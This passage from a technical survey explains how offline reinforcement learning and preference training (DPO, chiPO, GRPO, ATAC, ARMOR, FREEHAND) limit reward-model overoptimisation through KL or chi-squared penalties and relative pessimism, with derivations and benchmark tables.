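where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The guarantee is very loose. In a grid of 25 states with four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$ and $V_{\max}=1$, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes a threshold of about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to vary, and across 100,000 randomly generated datasets SPIBB beat earlier methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that may also lower the probability of rare actions has no such guarantee, but was usually better still.

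SPIBB needs counts, which are no use for free text, so language model training relies on distance.

### The KL-regularised objective and DPO

The usual distance for language models is KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,\hat r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

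The developer samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under the policy and the reference, and subtracts $\beta$ times the difference from the answer's score. If $\beta=0.1$ and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to give that answer, the answer loses $0.1\times\log 20$, or about 0.3 points.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define the policy

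$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If we put this in place of the reward, the reference cancels, and the objective for that prompt becomes

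$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

The best policy thus multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives B 2.7% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives B 99.6% of the time. If that one-point difference is an error in the reward model, the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ does almost nothing to limit its effect.

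Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it adds up every possible answer. DPO avoids it by using comparisons. When we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another to the same prompt, the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference, so the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ becomes

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

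DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss shown earlier. Training needs no fresh samples. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the older two-stage procedure on summaries and dialogue.

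The penalty is now implicit, and it can be weaker than the derivation suggests. Whatever the value of $\beta$, a single comparison can push the preferred answer's log-ratio up without limit, just as it can with a reward model's score. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, the preferred answer can also lose probability, which is one reason to add an imitation loss.

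Rafailov and colleagues assume that the answers in the dataset came from the reference. When the model that produced the answers is unavailable, they suggest first training a model to imitate the preferred answers and using that as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which brings the reference closer to the source of the data.

### Why KL may be too weak

Suppose the policy in the example has moved far enough to give B 99% of the time and A 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is

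$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.5$$

The chi-squared divergence is another measure of distance, which uses the ratio of probabilities itself where KL uses its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1=\frac{0.01^2}{0.99}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.01}-1\approx 97$$

If B had been a hundred times rarer in the reference, the KL divergence would only have doubled, to about 9, while the chi-squared divergence would have risen to about 9,800.

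Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the better guide to how far we can trust a reward model. (They define it with an extra factor of ½, so the example comes to about 48.5 in their units.) Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on an answer. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}^{\pi}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad C_{\text{avg}}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

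The coefficient $C_{\text{avg}}^{\pi}$ measures coverage by the average ratio of probabilities, whereas the earlier coefficient used the largest ratio. If the reward model is right about A and one point too high for B, it looks accurate on the reference's answers, where its mean squared error is only 0.01 because just 1% of them are B. On the new policy's answers, 99% of which are B, its average error is 0.99. The coefficient is about 98 here, so the bound on the average error is $\sqrt{98\times0.01}$, which is also 0.99.

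χPO changes one function in DPO. Wherever DPO uses $\log z$, with $z$ the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $z+\log z$, and it also limits the size of the resulting difference. This amounts to penalising the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The logarithm is needed because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some answers zero probability, and the step that removes the reward model then fails.

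In the example with $\beta=0.1$ and a one-point error in B's favour, the best policy under χPO's penalty gives B about 9% of the time, compared with 99.6% under KL. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under a KL penalty, but only by up to about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$ under χPO's. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

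Huang and colleagues prove that, for any policy $\pi$ one hopes to match, a suitable $\beta$ gives a trained policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{avg}}^{\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $V_{\max}$ here a limit on the reward differences that those policies can imply, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. As with other pessimistic methods, only the coverage of $\pi$ matters, whereas DPO's known guarantees need good coverage of every candidate. In one problem that Huang and colleagues constructed, DPO's shortfall shrinks only like $1/\log n$ even with the best $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With a million comparisons, these are about 0.07 and 0.001.

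The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the candidates include the best policy under the penalty, and that the answers in the dataset came from the reference. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 22,000 when $R_{\max}=5$. The theorem is therefore much more useful for judging how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for estimating its size.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small test on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset.

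| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With one pass at $\beta=0.05$, a common setting for DPO, the two methods performed equally well within the margin of error. χPO did better when training ran too long or the penalty was too light. On this evidence, χPO protects against badly chosen settings but doesn't produce a better policy than well-tuned DPO.

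### Distance as a crude measure of uncertainty

A more basic objection comes from Buckman and colleagues, who show exactly how a distance penalty throws information away. They begin with an ideal penalty, which adds up the uncertainty about each action that the policy would take. They then replace every one of these uncertainties with the largest error that is possible at all. What remains depends only on how far the policy has moved from the recorded behaviour:

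$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_{\text{data}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\hat\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the mix of actions in the dataset, TV is the share of probability that has moved to other actions in a given state, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of pessimism. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, no policy can collect more than 20 points in total. At $\alpha=1$, moving a tenth of the probability in one state costs 40. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, here 0.05, no change can pay for itself and the algorithm only imitates.

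More data do not reduce this penalty. Buckman and colleagues tested the penalised method on four small Atari-like games, where it copied good behaviour well and improved somewhat on more exploratory data. But on Freeway, it barely beat imitation, even when the data were varied enough for an unpenalised method to be nearly optimal. They concluded that research should move to better measures of uncertainty.

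Huang and colleagues give a partial answer. If the dataset consists of $n$ answers from the reference, an answer with reference probability $p$ appears about $np$ times. A large ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then means that the policy relies on answers with few samples, so the distance carries information about uncertainty. They also shrink $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty fades as data accumulate. Buckman and colleagues had considered a fading weight, but objected that justifying it would require an uncertainty measure. Huang and colleagues' analysis supplies one, but only for data from the reference.

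### When the data come from another model

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* what can go wrong without that condition. Their first result concerns three possible answers with rewards between 0 and 1. In the case they illustrate, the starting model gives all three equally often, while the dataset contains the best answer, A, many times and a bad answer, C, hardly at all. Even if A is better by a full point, C wins a comparison between them 27% of the time. If the only such comparison favours C, training raises C's probability relative to A's, and the policy gives C too much weight. For any dataset size, there are problems like this where DPO has at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. The same holds for two DPO variants, IPO and SimPO, and for χPO with $\beta$ up to ⅓.

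A small divergence gives no protection here. The theorem's conditions keep every policy within a KL divergence of about 0.12 from the uniform starting model, compared with 4.5 in the earlier example.

The second result covers the opposite error. The starting model, which the methods are supposed to stay close to, is already the best policy available, but its most likely answer is rare in the data and happens to lose. With the same probability of about 10%, DPO and χPO (for $\beta$ up to 1) then make the model worse by more than 0.1.

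Neither result contradicts χPO's guarantee, which applies only when the dataset's answers come from the starting model. If they had come from a starting model that gives C a third of the time, C would have appeared in the dataset many times. UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Rashidinejad and Tian also trained models in both situations. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for 8-billion-parameter models, including those trained with their own method, POWER-DL.

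| Data | Starting model | DPO | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, answers from other models | 8.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| UltraFeedback, answers from other models | 4.8 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 27.0 |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, the model's own answers | 33.4 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, the model's own answers | 33.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 49.0 |

χPO did much worse than DPO when trained on other models' answers. The two were about equal on this benchmark when trained on the model's own answers, and each won once on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. A likely explanation is that the stronger penalty kept the policy close to a weak starting model when the dataset contained much better answers. But the starting model also changed along with the dataset, and the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method.

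POWER-DL drops the distance penalty. It rewards varied output, adds an imitation loss on preferred answers, and gradually changes the preference labels during training. The changing labels keep the model's preferences near where they started for rarely compared pairs, but let the model learn from the data for well-covered pairs. This resembles SPIBB's rule of following the reference only where the data are sparse, but POWER-DL doesn't need a count for every answer.

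### KL without added pessimism

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) seems to point the other way. It studies a game in which two players' policies answer the same prompt and the payoff is, for example, how often people prefer the first answer. Each player also incurs a KL penalty for moving away from a common reference. The algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium, the pair of policies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone. It makes no allowance for uncertainty, yet its error shrinks like $1/n$ in the number of samples $n$, while earlier pessimistic methods guaranteed only $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times more data cuts the first bound to a hundredth and the second to a tenth.

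The faster rate comes from the smoothness of the KL-regularised optimum. When estimated rewards change slightly, the probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$ change only slightly, and a small move near a smooth maximum lowers the objective very little. For one player facing a fixed opponent, Zhang and colleagues' lemmas imply that payoff errors of at most $\varepsilon$ lower the objective by no more than $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ but 0.5 at $\beta=0.01$, so the benefit disappears as the penalty gets lighter.

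Two conditions limit how far this result applies to overoptimisation. The error measure includes the KL penalty in the payoff, so the theorem shows fast progress towards the best policy for a given $\beta$ and reference, which may still be poor if the reference is bad. The theorem also requires the data to cover every policy that one player might switch to while the other plays the equilibrium. That rules out the thin coverage behind the failures that Huang and colleagues and Rashidinejad and Tian describe. The dispute is about what to do when coverage is thin, since KL alone is enough when it is broad.

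### The KL penalty in recent training recipes

Many recent projects sample new answers throughout training but use the same kind of penalty. A popular algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The standard version subtracts a KL penalty with a fixed weight, and estimates it for each word or word fragment by

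$$u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

This has the KL divergence as its average but, unlike a single log-ratio, is never negative.

Several papers from 2026 keep the penalty. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses the starting model as a fixed reference. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, does the same. It sets the penalty weight to 0.1, explicitly to prevent overoptimisation. *expo* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adapts during training.

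The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains from scratch and has no separate reference model, so its penalty, with a weight of 0.04, measures distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. Without this penalty, errors rose during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. This shows that a penalty can stabilise training, but a reference that moves with the policy does not limit the policy's total drift.

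*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, has no KL penalty or reference model. The stated reason was that the policy and the reference together did not fit in the memory of the project's two H100 processors. These five papers are too few to show what the large laboratories do.

Leaving out the penalty is easier to defend for a model like Aryabhata 2, whose reward combines the correctness of the answer with its format, because such a reward has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model fitted to human preferences. Aryabhata 2 does use a modified form of GRPO's clipping that sets different limits for increases and decreases in probability. Clipping limits how much the policy gains from a large change in a single update, but many small updates can still move it far from its starting point.

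## Guaranteeing improvement over a comparison policy

A distance penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't guarantee that the move is an improvement. In Rashidinejad and Tian's second result, the starting model was already the best policy available, but DPO and χPO could still make it worse. A developer who already has acceptable outputs may want a guarantee that training will not produce worse ones. Relative pessimism can provide this guarantee. It judges a policy by the smallest improvement over a comparison policy that is consistent with the data, whereas ordinary pessimism uses the policy's lowest value consistent with the data.

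### Why the result cannot be worse

Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the average reward of $\pi$ if the reward function were $r$, and $\Pi$ for the set of policies that training can produce. As before, $\mathcal{R}_D$ is the set of reward functions that fit the dataset acceptably well. Relative pessimism chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_D}\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})\big]$$

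The subtraction happens inside the minimum, so the same reward function always scores both policies. The guarantee then takes one line:

$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{base}})\;\ge\;G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;G(\pi_{\text{base}})\;=\;0$$

The first step assumes that the true reward function belongs to $\mathcal{R}_D$, so the true improvement is at least the smallest improvement under any reward function in that set. The second step assumes that $\pi_{\text{base}}$ belongs to $\Pi$, so its $G$ cannot exceed that of $\hat\pi$, which has the highest $G$ in $\Pi$. The last step needs no assumption, because a policy's improvement over itself is zero under every reward function.

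Either assumption can fail in practice. The true reward may lie outside $\mathcal{R}_D$ because the reward model cannot represent what people value, or because the developer required too close a fit to the data. The comparison policy may lie outside $\Pi$ if, for example, skilled writers wrote the references and the trained model is too small to match their writing.

The argument also depends on the algorithm solving both optimisation problems. If it stops at a policy whose $G$ is 0.05 below the best, that policy is at most 0.05 worse than the comparison policy. An incomplete search over reward functions is more dangerous, because it overstates $G$ by an unknown amount.

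The proof assumes nothing about the size or coverage of the dataset. With little data, $\mathcal{R}_D$ is large, almost no change looks safe under every reward function in it, and the algorithm keeps the comparison policy or an equivalent one. The guarantee is therefore only that the new policy is no worse than the comparison policy, and any improvement has to come from the data. Loosening the standard of fit only adds reward functions to $\mathcal{R}_D$, so the guarantee holds for every standard loose enough to include the true reward function. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this property robust policy improvement.

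### How the two kinds of pessimism differ

Suppose a prompt has a human answer $h$ and two model answers, $a$ and $b$, and two reward models fit the data.

| | $h$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the first reward model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Score from the second reward model | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Smallest gain over $h$ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Ordinary pessimism, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute, picks the answer with the highest worst-case score, which is $b$. All three worst-case scores come from the first reward model, so the second doesn't affect the choice, even though it scores $b$ far below the human answer $h$. Pessimism relative to $h$ picks $a$, which gains 0.1 under either reward model, while $b$ would gain 0.2 under the first but lose 0.5 under the second. Choosing at random between $a$ and $b$ would not improve the worst case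 under either rule.

Choosing $b$ guarantees a score of at least 0.4 in either case, while $a$ may score only 0.3. But $b$ may also score 0.5 less than $h$. A developer who could have used $h$ will usually care more about falling that far below it than about the risk of scoring only 0.3.

The two rules also respond differently to a badly chosen error threshold. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) developed absolute pessimism for tasks with several steps. For each candidate policy, its algorithm keeps every value function whose error on the records stays below a threshold. It then picks the policy whose lowest value under these functions is highest. The guarantee requires a particular threshold, which depends on how closely the available functions can approximate the true values, something developers rarely know. If the threshold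 is far too loose, every policy has the same worst case under absolute pessimism and the choice becomes arbitrary, whereas relative pessimism falls back on the comparison policy.

### ATAC, a game between a policy and its critic

Cheng and colleagues turned relative pessimism into an algorithm, ATAC, that uses the behaviour policy as the comparison policy. It trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic $f(x,y)$, which estimates total future reward as $Q$ did in TD3+BC. The critic's training makes the policy look as bad as the records allow:

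$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi,f^\pi),\qquad f^\pi=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[L(\pi,f)+\omega\,E(\pi,f)\big]$$

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,\pi)-f(x,y)\big]$$

$$E(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x,y)-r(x,y)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}f(x',\pi)\big)^2\Big]$$

The outer averages run over recorded states and actions, $x'$ is the state that follows, and $f(x,\pi)$ is the critic's average score for the actions that $\pi$ would take in $x$. $L$ is the critic's average score for the policy's actions minus its average score for the recorded actions. $E$ is the Bellman error, which is zero when the critic's score for each action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted score at $x'$.

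The weight $\omega$ sets how closely the critic must agree with the recorded rewards. Cheng and colleagues call it $\beta$, but a larger $\omega$ ties the policy less tightly to the reference, which is the opposite of what a larger $\beta$ does in a KL penalty. The policy and critic are in what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first as the leader and the critic responds as the follower.

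Proposition 3 of their paper shows that $L(\pi,f^\pi)$ never overstates the policy's real improvement. Let $V(\pi)$ now be the expected total discounted reward, and let $Q^\pi$ be the true value function of $\pi$. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives

$$(1-\gamma)\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{data}})\big]=L(\pi,Q^\pi)$$

True values have no Bellman error, so adding $\omega E(\pi,Q^\pi)$ changes nothing. Since $f^\pi$ minimises $L+\omega E$, and $E$ is never negative,

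$$L(\pi,Q^\pi)+\omega E(\pi,Q^\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi,f^\pi)+\omega E(\pi,f^\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi,f^\pi)$$

For the behaviour policy, $L$ is zero under any critic, because its actions and the recorded ones have the same average score. The maximum of $L(\pi,f^\pi)$ is therefore at least zero, and the real improvement of the maximising policy over the behaviour policy is at least as large as that maximum. This relies on the same two assumptions as before, in a new form: $\mathcal F$ must contain the true value function of every candidate policy, and $\Pi$ must contain the behaviour policy.

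This argument works for any $\omega\ge0$, including zero. At zero, the rewards don't constrain the critic. If $\mathcal F$ is rich enough, then for any policy that behaves differently from the data, some critic scores the recorded actions higher, so the only safe choice is to imitate. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning. As $\omega$ rises, the critic must be more consistent with the recorded rewards, so fewer critics can score a changed policy below the data, and the policy can depart from the recorded behaviour.

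With a finite dataset, the guarantee acquires a margin. Apart from optimisation error, the policy can fall short of the behaviour policy by at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\omega V_{\max}\,d}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of records and $d$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and critics. The second term stays below the first until $\omega$ reaches about $\sqrt{N/d}/V_{\max}$. With a million records, $d=100$ and $V_{\max}=1$, this is 100. However, Cheng and colleagues' separate guarantee, that ATAC can match the best policy the data cover well, uses an $\omega$ that grows like $N^{2/3}$. At that setting, the margin shrinks only like $N^{-1/3}$. A thousand times more data then reduces it to a tenth, compared with about a thirtieth for a small $\omega$.

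### ATAC's results

In the practical version, the critic and the policy are neural networks. The critic learns a thousand times faster than the policy, so it has nearly adjusted to the current policy before the policy changes much. Training begins with plain imitation.

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, and the scores are on the same scale as the TD3+BC results. They also built an absolute version of ATAC, which minimises the policy's estimated value at the start of the task instead of its lead over the recorded actions. The average in the first row covers nine datasets, three for each of three walking robots. Each robot has one dataset from a half-trained policy, one from the records of that policy's training, and one that mixes half-trained and expert behaviour.

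| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute version | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine walking datasets | 46.1 | 88.0 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed with expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 97.9 |
| Hopper, mixed with expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 112.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Pen-turning hand, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | – |

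The comparison between ATAC and its absolute version is the most informative because the two share nearly all their code. ATAC scored above the behaviour policy on all nine walking datasets, while the absolute version scored below it on three, even though Cheng and colleagues had tuned its $\omega$ separately for each dataset. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of $\omega$ from 0.01 to 10, but the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. ATAC's lead over TD3+BC is weaker evidence, since Cheng and colleagues copied the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. They also chose $\omega$ by testing policies in the simulator, as in the BRAC experiments.

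On all eight datasets of human demonstrations with a simulated hand, ATAC and every other method tested scored below the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the behaviour policy lay outside the policy class, which would violate an assumption of the guarantee. A person's next movement may depend on what they did a few seconds earlier, but ATAC's policy uses only the current state. A language model avoids this problem because it conditions on all the preceding text, but human writers may still use knowledge that is missing from the prompt, as the hotel managers did.

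The game is also harder to solve than an ordinary offline objective. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient method only for linear value functions and a simple family of policies, so their guarantee does not strictly cover the neural networks they tested.

### ARMOR, and references that did not produce the data

ATAC guarantees improvement only over the policy that collected the data, which may not be the one a developer wants to beat. ARMOR, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, extends the guarantee to any reference policy the developer can query.

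It replaces the critic's part in the worst case with a world model $M$, which predicts the reward and the next state after each action. The algorithm considers every world model that fits the records nearly as well as the best one:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\big[V_M(\pi)-V_M(\pi_{\text{base}})\big]$$

$$\mathcal M_\alpha=\Big\{M\in\mathcal M:\ \ell_D(M)\le\min_{M'\in\mathcal M}\ell_D(M')+\alpha\Big\}$$

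$$\ell_D(M)=\sum_{(x,y,r,x')\in D}\left[-\log P_M(x'\mid x,y)+\frac{(r_M(x,y)-r)^2}{V_{\max}^2}\right]$$

The loss $\ell_D$ is low when the model assigns high probability to the recorded next states and predicts the recorded rewards accurately. The setting $\alpha$ limits how much worse a model's fit may be than the best fit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate ARMOR with five positions in a row. The agent starts in the middle, the left end pays 0.1, and the right end pays 1.0. The dataset contains only trips to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. The data therefore fit both a world in which the agent can reach the right end and collect 1.0 and a world in which something blocks the way. Under absolute pessimism, the best policy is to go left, which guarantees 0.1. Relative to the reference, however, going left could lose 0.9, while going right makes no difference in either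 world because the reference also goes right. ARMOR therefore goes right, and in the true world it collects 1.0.

By the same reasoning, ARMOR would have gone right even if the way really had been blocked. It would then have earned nothing, even though the data showed a certain reward of 0.1 on the left. The guarantee would still have held, because the reference would have earned nothing either. Where the data provide no evidence, ARMOR relies entirely on the reference, so a developer should choose a reference that is reliable in those situations.

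Theorem 3 of their paper states the general result. If the true world belongs to $\mathcal M$, the reference belongs to $\Pi$, and $\alpha\ge c\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$ for a fixed constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy is no worse than the reference. The proof is the one-line argument above, with world models in place of reward functions. The condition on $\alpha$ only ensures that the selection keeps the true world. For a million candidate models and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 17, regardless of the size of the dataset. Because $\ell_D$ sums over all records, a fixed $\alpha$ allows less error per record as the dataset grows.

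ARMOR's guarantee, unlike ATAC's, has no error margin for finite data. ATAC compares the policy with a sample of the behaviour policy's actions, and even the behaviour policy differs slightly from such a sample. ARMOR can query the reference policy in any state, so the reference's improvement over itself is exactly zero. If the true world or the reference lies slightly outside the classes considered, the guarantee does include a margin, whose size depends on how far outside they lie.

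A separate theorem covers how well ARMOR can match better policies, and that one does depend on coverage.

### ARMOR's experiments

ARMOR averaged 87.6 on the nine walking datasets when its reference was a policy that imitates the data, about the same as ATAC's 88.0. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a version in which the critics were still trained adversarially but the world model was not. The average fell only to 84.7, but results became less stable. On one Hopper dataset, the score dropped from 97.1 to 82.7 and the spread between runs grew from about 5 points to 23. On these tasks, the adversarial world model seems to matter more for reliability than for average performance.

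The test of the guarantee used a reference policy trained on expert data and gave ARMOR lower-quality datasets, so that the reference often took actions missing from the data. Of the 14 datasets, six were for walking robots and eight were built from human control of the simulated hand. ARMOR's policy added a learned correction to the reference's action.

ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. In 12 cases, the reference was better than what ARMOR had learned from the data alone, so ARMOR succeeded mostly by preserving a good reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted a result as "no worse" if the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test because the intervals of noisy results overlap easily. The design also favoured ARMOR, since a correction near zero is enough to match the reference. Building the trained policy around the reference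 is a practical way to satisfy the second assumption, because it places the reference in the policy class by construction.

In practice, the guarantee fails if the adversary's training is too weak to find the worst world model. The range of safe settings applies only to the amount of pessimism, so a developer still has to tune the learning rates and other settings.

### References that relative pessimism cannot improve

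Even if ARMOR never makes a policy worse, running it again with its own output as the new reference brings no further improvement, as the three answers show. The first round replaces $h$ with $a$. In a second round, $b$ would gain 0.1 over $a$ under the first reward model but lose 0.6 under the second, so ARMOR keeps $a$. If the developer had started from $b$, ARMOR would have kept $b$, because both other answers score lower under the first reward model.

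Bhardwaj and colleagues prove in general that, with the same set of plausible models, relative pessimism cannot improve on a policy that came from absolute pessimism, on the result of an earlier round, or on the best policy for any single model in the set. Even a reckless policy that maximises return under the most optimistic plausible model cannot be improved this way, because changing it would always be a mistake under at least one plausible model. They conclude that the reference is part of the definition of the goal and should not be treated as a setting to tune.

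For language models, this is a reason to choose a comparison policy that the optimisation did not produce. A chatbot that already maximises one plausible reward model is a poor choice, because further training on the same preference comparisons cannot be guaranteed to correct its errors. Human answers or samples from the starting model leave more room for a guaranteed improvement.

### Why preference data need a comparison policy anyway

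Preference data give a more basic reason to subtract a reference's score. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so we can add 1 to every score from the first reward model in the earlier table without changing how well it fits. The answers $h$, $a$ and $b$ then score 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The lowest scores across both reward models become 1.0, 1.1 and 0.5, so absolute pessimism now chooses $a$ instead of $b$. Its choice therefore depends on a constant that the data cannot determine. This constant cancels when we subtract the score of $h$, so the gains over $h$ do not change.

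Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built this subtraction into an algorithm called FREEHAND. In their setting, people compare trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, such as a chatbot's whole answer. FREEHAND first fits a reward function to the recorded choices in the usual way. It then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the best one's. If $\zeta=3$, for example, it keeps reward functions that make the full set of choices up to about 20 times less probable than the best one does. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case lead over a comparison distribution, as in the formula for $G$.

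Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance to ATAC superficial, because Cheng and colleagues subtracted the reference to make the result robust to the choice of settings. But the subtraction serves both papers' purposes. If the true reward function is among the candidates, FREEHAND's policy is also no worse than the comparison distribution.

For that distribution, Zhan and colleagues recommend one of the two sources of answers in the dataset. If each pair has one answer from source 0 and one from source 1, the developer can subtract the average score of the recorded source 1 answers, without access to the model or person that wrote them. This choice also limits how much coverage the main theorem requires. The resulting policy's answers are on average at least as good as those from source 1, apart from a small sampling error.

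This is a modest standard, because source 1 includes rejected answers as well as preferred ones. In RPO, which adds an imitation loss, Liu, Lu and colleagues set a higher standard by using only the preferred answers. A guarantee relative to the preferred answers is useful only if the trained model could produce answers like them.

FREEHAND is mainly a theoretical method, since finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on fit with a penalty, so that the reward function solves

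$$\min_r\;\Big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})-\beta\sum_{n}\log P_r(\text{recorded choice }n)\Big]$$

where $\beta$ now sets the importance of fitting the comparisons. Training can then alternate between the policy and the reward function. Each update of the reward function lowers the score of an answer sampled from the policy, raises the score of a reference answer, and improves the fit to a recorded choice. Each update of the policy raises its score under the current reward function. Zhan and colleagues describe this version but do not test it.

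### APPO, a practical successor

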